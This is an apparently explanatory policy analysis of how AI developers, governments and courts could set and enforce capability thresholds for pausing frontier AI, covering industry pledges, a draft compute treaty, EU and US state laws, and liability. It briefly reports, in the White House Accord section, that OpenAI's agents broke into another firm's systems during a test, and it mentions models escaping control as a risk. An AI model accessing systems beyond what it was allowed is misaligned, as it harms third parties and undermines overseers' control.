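Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026), and Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies, though the announcement doesn't mention AGI or explain what happened to the rights to research methods. But a declaration of AGI would no longer end the payments or Microsoft's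 exclusivity, which were two of its main effects.

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so Microsoft had to worry that it would do so too early. A safety trigger creates the opposite incentive. Declaring a dangerous capability obliges a developer to stop work, so its rivals and the public have to worry that it will delay the declaration. An expert panel that acts only after a declaration can reject a premature one, but can't do anything about a company that stays silent. Whoever adjudicates a pause would therefore need the power to open an inquiry without waiting for a declaration, and to demand access to the model.

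The history of the clause also shows how easily the parties to an agreement can change it. OpenAI and Microsoft both consented to the amendments, so neither wronged the other. Developers that had agreed to pause could likewise release one another just as their models approached the trigger, and the people exposed to the danger would have no say. The agreement could prevent this by requiring someone outside the industry, such as a regulator, to consent to any change that weakens it.

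### Offers open at the end of 2026

Three documents published between June and November 2026 set out commitments or principles that several developers could share. None contains a capability threshold that more than one developer has accepted.

| Document | Who has accepted it | What they have accepted | What sets off the duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement, June | Anthropic | An expectation that it would slow down or pause | Other developers at or near the frontier verifiably doing the same | Verification systems that did not yet exist |
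| White House Accord, 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls and three layers of oversight | Training or deploying frontier models, whatever their capabilities | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |
| OpenAI's principles, 30 November | OpenAI | Support for limits on superintelligence and for proof of safeguards at each threshold | Shared capability thresholds that nobody has set | Not specified |

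#### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic says "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", which is a forecast of its own behaviour rather than a promise. If every rival verifiably stopped and Anthropic carried on, it would owe them an explanation, but they couldn't say it had broken an agreement.

The offer also doesn't specify a capability that would trigger the pause, a condition for resuming or an adjudicator, all of which are on Anthropic's own list. Anthropic wants several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes the proposal as an extremely complex process of AI arms control.

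Another developer could respond to it by proposing a test and a list of the companies that would have to take part, and Anthropic would then have to accept, refuse or suggest something else. Anthropic also said that its research institute would help build the necessary verification systems, hold discussions with other companies and policymakers, and publish the results, a plan that doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

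Anthropic argues that a company could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause and would mainly change which company leads. Its later decision to delay pretraining by at least six weeks shows that it will accept a limited setback without waiting for its rivals.

#### The White House Accord

Six companies have accepted the same text in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* reports that the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it alongside President Trump, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. All six signatories have the authority to speak for their companies. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not among the signatories.

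The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's one-page text. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team must confirm that the controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator must also assess them. A board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

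Some of these duties are fairly specific. If a company's agents broke into another firm's systems during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, outsiders could now cite a commitment that the company's leader had signed. But the accord's stated response to a problem is to fix it. Because the accord sets no threshold at which training must stop, a company could carry out all four layers and continue to train a model of any capability.

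Under the accord, each company says it is committed to the controls whether or not the law requires them, and no company's duty depends on what the others do. This makes it harder for a company to use a rival's failure as an excuse, but it also leaves the companies without an agreed response if one ignores the accord.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", which seems a fair description of a public commitment by people with the authority to make it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits under very different standards.

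The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. These meetings could eventually produce a shared trigger. But the document is still voluntary despite Trump's signature, so companies that used the meetings to agree on a pause would still face the antitrust problem.

#### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI published its proposal on the same day that Amodei put forward ideas for legislation. The proposal's first principle is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

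The principles address different dangers. A developer might satisfy the second by showing that its model is well aligned and secure. OpenAI argues that limits would still be necessary, because humans could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow.

The limits could become ineffective if they rise with human capabilities. Suppose developers agreed to build nothing more than twice as capable as the best human teams, and AI tools then made those teams three times as capable. The limit would triple, even though people working without AI would be no better at understanding AI systems than before. The parties would have to specify whether they were measuring people with or without AI assistance.

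It isn't obvious how perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure, would show how far a model had surpassed people in general.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers followed the rules, or what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI's main argument for a common standard is about competition. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company's view that shared standards would allow progress without putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage".

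OpenAI also wrote that every frontier developer should be willing to match OpenAI's commitment to put human control ahead of building superintelligence. No other developer appears to have accepted the proposal by early December. A developer that accepted it would not yet have a duty to stop at any particular point, because the developers would still have to agree on the thresholds.

### A draft treaty based on compute

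Governments could accept a trigger and then impose it on their developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. No government has accepted the draft, and they acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

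The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of an executive council, with a technical body coordinating the restrictions and the inspections. The draft sorts new training runs by the compute they use:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval, and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.

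The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would cover training on the scale of some models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones on that scale.

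Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. Training methods will also probably improve before any treaty takes effect, so a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a more capable model than it does today.

The ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. This is close to the open-ended pause that critics of the industry have demanded, except that governments would accept it and decide when to lift it. Having only two countries on the council at first would make the treaty easier to adjust, but it would also let those two loosen the limits if they both wanted to race again.

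A treaty can't bind a country that hasn't joined, yet this one would fail if such a country continued the development it restricts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would pressure those that refused, through measures such as sanctions and chip export controls, and would disrupt their development of superintelligence if necessary. A country that gave in to this pressure would still not have accepted any duty under the treaty.

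This lack of trust largely explains the choice of compute over capability. To apply a capability threshold, inspectors would need access to each country's most advanced models and would have to agree on what the tests showed. They also could not test a model that a government had hidden. Frontier training, by contrast, takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. The coalition could locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. A compute limit also applies before training starts.

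The low limits make this harder, because inspectors would have to find fairly small groups of chips as well as large data centres. If a modern chip performs 2 × 10^15 useful operations a second, a hundred of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 58 days, and a single chip would reach 10^22 in the same time. The draft relies on intelligence agencies, power consumption records, inspections and whistleblowers, among other methods, to locate the chips.

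Better algorithms would make the permitted runs more powerful every year, so the draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips, so the coalition would have to enforce this ban through interviews, whistleblowers and similar methods. A government that doubted its rivals' honesty would probably find these methods much less reassuring than a count of their chips.

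## Laws that bind a developer without its agreement

A government can impose a trigger on developers without a treaty. It can write the trigger into its own law, as the European Union did with training compute, or it can require each developer to write one and penalise those that don't follow their own, as California does. Under both approaches the developer has a duty whether or not it agrees, but the EU chose the level at which the duty begins, while California leaves that choice to each developer.

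### The European Union's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters and whether or not it agrees to the rules. A developer can avoid the Act by keeping its models off that market.

Under the EU AI Act, the heaviest duties on model providers apply to those whose models pose "systemic risk". Article 51 places a model in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, the article presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is only a proxy, so the European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel, and a provider can argue that a model above it doesn't belong in the category.

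Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. In that notice, the provider may contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. For instance, it might show that it trained the model inefficiently and that the model is far weaker than the leading ones. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons and at least six months after the designation.

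The developer therefore has the burden of proof, as it did when companies added safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. Here, however, an outside authority decides whether the developer has met that burden.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a model that crosses the compute threshold must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Crossing the threshold does not itself require the provider to stop, but the Commission can judge a model too dangerous to sell and, under Article 93, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

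artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, for withholding information, or for refusing access to a model.

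### Meta's refusal and the Code of Practice

Article 55 describes its duties in general terms, so the EU published a Code of Practice that explains how a provider can fulfil them. Signing is voluntary, and in July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act.

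Meta's refusal to sign the Code left the compute threshold, its duties under the Act and the possible fines unchanged, but it changed how Meta has to show that it complies. A signatory can point to the measures in the Code, whereas Meta must demonstrate that it has found other adequate means, which the Commission then assesses. Meta also gives up a possible advantage if it is fined, because the Commission has to take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

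Signatories accept something close to an if-then commitment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, each signatory defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its models haven't yet reached, and explains why it considers a given level acceptable. The tiers may depend on what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how much harm it is likely to cause. The signatory must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It may go ahead with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or may soon become so, it must act, for example by strengthening its safeguards, restricting use or withdrawing the model.

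The tiers also need a safety margin. Suppose a signatory decides that a model is unacceptable once it gives a novice a 10 percent chance of completing a weapon, and that its tests may miss a third of what the model can do. A measured 7 percent could mean a true 10.5 percent, so the signatory should treat that model as unacceptable.

Developers still choose their own tiers under the Code and could choose lenient ones. But a signatory has to give the EU's AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The Office can then compare companies' tiers, which outsiders have struggled to do. Following the Code also doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act, so a signatory with an indefensible tier could still face enforcement.

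### California's duty to follow a framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, lets the developer set the level of every capability threshold. The law uses compute only to determine which companies it covers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue including that of affiliates exceeds $500 million, must have a framework.

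Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards based on those assessments, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

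The law defines the harm but sets no capability level. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, so the law incorporates the developers' objection about marginal risk.

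The law does not require a framework to include a pause, but a developer that promises one must keep the promise while the framework is in force. Previously, a company that ignored its own threshold mainly risked embarrassment. Now California's Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Attorney General can also act against materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

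That maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a leading developer. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much about every ten minutes. If a delay required by its threshold would cost it $100 million in sales, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 1 percent of that amount. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long breach might cost more.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the Attorney General first has to find out about the breach. The law helps by protecting employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations, and by requiring developers to report critical incidents within 15 days. According to the California Assembly's record of the bill, an earlier version would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them.

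Developers can still revise their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. This should expose some of the quiet weakening that Zhu found in his study of revisions, though the justification may come after the developer has acted on the change. If a company loosened a threshold on Monday, released a model on Tuesday and published the change three weeks later, it would be unclear from the text which version governed the release. The company could claim to have complied with the new version, and the Attorney General could answer that the old version, which was still the published one, applied on Tuesday.

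### New York and Illinois

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the means to check them. It notes that this approach has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

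New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The state itself had written that trigger, though courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the prohibition.

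Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Audits could fill a gap in California's law, where the Attorney General depends largely on what developers and their employees disclose. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework does not test whether that framework is strict enough, so a company could pass every audit with a threshold that its models will never reach.

### Published promises and consumer law

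Older American laws can also give a published promise some legal force, though they don't mention capability thresholds. Each requires the person bringing the case to prove something different.

| Legal basis | Who can bring a case | What they must prove | What the developer faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | The developer broke its framework or made a materially false statement about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
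| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The developer misled reasonable customers about something that mattered to them | Usually an order governing its future conduct, with fines for breaking the order |
| Negligence | People the model harmed | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Compensation for the harm |

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who interpret it reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

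The closest precedents involve privacy policies, which companies also write themselves and publish without anyone's signature. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, but rented it to marketers. It then rewrote its policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. Gateway settled the case.

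A court might treat a developer's safety framework as commercial speech, which the law protects less than political debate, at least when the developer uses it to reassure buyers. This could be true even if the developer says the framework isn't advertising. Nike made a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), after an activist accused it of lying in press releases and letters about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held that such statements could be commercial speech because Nike was describing its own operations to an audience that included its customers.

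The strongest deception case would involve a false statement about the present. For example, a developer might announce that a model was below its threshold when its own tests showed the opposite, and a bank might choose the model for its safety as a result. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, though it can be deceptive if the company never intended to keep it or kept advertising it after abandoning it. But a customer who reads that a company may revise its policy can't reasonably assume it will never change. Anthropic's public withdrawal of its pledge to pause would therefore make a weak case, unless the company had given particular customers firmer assurances.

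### Thresholds as evidence of negligence

A safety framework may matter more after an accident. To win a negligence case, a victim generally has to show that the developer had a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, and that this caused the harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

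B < P × L

If a $20 million safeguard would have removed a 5 percent chance of a $1 billion loss, a reasonable developer would have paid for it, because the expected loss was $50 million.

A developer's threshold can help the victim with both sides of this calculation. If the company wrote that a model above a certain level could help novices make weapons, it can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the danger. If it also listed the safeguards such a model needed, it evidently thought they were practical. But American courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard, so a developer that promised more than reasonable care and fell slightly short of that promise may not have been negligent.

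A developer cannot defend a weak threshold just by showing that its rivals' were equally weak. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand's court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

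Even a trigger that the developer never accepted could be used as evidence in such a case. If a critic had warned that a particular behaviour would lead to a particular harm, and it did, the victims could use the warning to show that the harm was foreseeable. The warning would help them most if it was specific and the developer had received it. The developer could still argue that stopping wasn't a reasonable response.

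Negligence law works poorly for the largest risks. Victims can sue only after they are harmed, and they may struggle to prove that one company's model caused the harm, especially if a criminal used several models. A company also can't pay more than it has, so a developer worth $100 billion that risks causing $1 trillion in damage stands to lose at most a tenth of that amount.

### The incentive to promise less

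These laws give a developer a reason to write weaker promises. "We will consider outside testing" is much harder to break than "we will not deploy until outside testers approve the safeguards," and SB 53 doesn't require the stronger wording. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed a framework should be as it implements the law.

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because, it said, developers would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face penalties. But on 19 December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law to enforce, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. This made it the first major AI company to detail its compliance plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear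 threats, and loss of control. Anthropic said that it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy" and reflect what the company considers best practice.

Mowshowitz sees this as evidence that a company will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real" if it needs to. He worries that developers could game legally required risk reports in the same way. Anthropic's choice has a reasonable defence: companies would stop publishing ambitious goals if every one became a legal duty, and a separate voluntary policy lets Anthropic aim higher than the law requires. But the public then has to rely on Anthropic's goodwill for anything that appears only in the voluntary policy.

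The separation between Anthropic's voluntary policy and the framework the law requires may also be incomplete. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and Anthropic still introduces its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Attorney General could argue that the policy meets the definition whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic would presumably reply that the law requires one framework and that it has published one. Even if Anthropic won that argument, the ban on false statements would still cover anything it claims about how it manages catastrophic risk, including claims about its voluntary policy.

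A $1 million penalty by itself seems too small to explain much caution in what developers promise. Fear that victims could use a promise as evidence in a billion-dollar negligence case is a better reason for a company's lawyers to soften it. The most direct remedy is for the law to set a minimum that every framework must contain, so that a developer can't escape a duty by leaving it out.

### Bills before Congress

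Congress could replace much of this state legislation, but it had passed no comprehensive AI law as of 2 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Transparency and incident reporting are central to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Illinois will also require audits.

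Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the same two members had circulated a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in that time. On 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised bill that would leave stricter state laws in force.

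According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a September draft of the bill would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The power to block models could stop a developer that had never promised to stop.

Any bill that this Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what shape AI legislation will take. President Trump could also veto a bill. His administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and it helped stop a Utah bill that resembled SB 53.

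### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes a law that would do much more than hold companies to their own frameworks. In June Amodei had already written that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough". His five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarise them in similar terms:

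- Companies would assess risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as when they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in areas such as biology, cyber security and loss of control. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
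- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

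The last principle is a capability threshold written by the state. Amodei prefers it to a limit on compute and would have a qualified agency choose the levels, but he proposes none himself. The waiting period also needs a threshold, to define when a model is "much more capable" than the one before. If a 20 percent improvement on some test triggered the wait, a company could release a series of models that each improved by 15 percent without waiting, unless the agency measured the total gain since the last wait.

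An earlier Anthropic proposal would have allowed the government to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the same figures that SB 53 uses. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported in October on the proposal, a confidential draft for Congress that Politico had obtained. The proposal's thresholds measure harm, so an agency would still have to decide which capabilities make such harm likely enough. A model with a one in a million chance of causing $2 billion in damage threatens that amount in some sense, but few people would want to block it for that reason.

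Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also argues that a company that obeys the new rules should remain liable if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points but doubts that the tests and risk assessments would constrain companies. He asks who would audit the assessments and decide whether they were good enough, and suggests that evaluators inside the companies might be part of the answer.

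Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts think the plan is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would instead permanently ban superintelligent AI. A ban would remove the need to agree on what counts as matching safety, but regulators would still need a definition of superintelligence precise enough to apply before a company built it.

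From the opposite side, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan depends entirely on the regulator and does nothing to constrain its officials. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also quotes his complaint that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Exempting smaller developers answers part of this, although a newcomer would face the full rules just as it caught up. The worry about officials is harder to dismiss, because a regulator that can block a model could do so for political reasons, or approve a dangerous one under pressure. Amodei would require clear procedures for blocking a model. Published thresholds would also help, since a developer could show a court that its model was below them, and the public could see when an agency had ignored them.

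Trump argues for lighter rules because China might catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei would address that risk by combining domestic regulation with stricter controls on chip exports, an end to China's remote access to data centres, and better protection of model weights. If these measures preserved the American lead, developers would have time to wait at a threshold. If they didn't, Congress would face the same pressure as companies to loosen the thresholds, but could loosen them only by a public vote or through an agency that answers to it.
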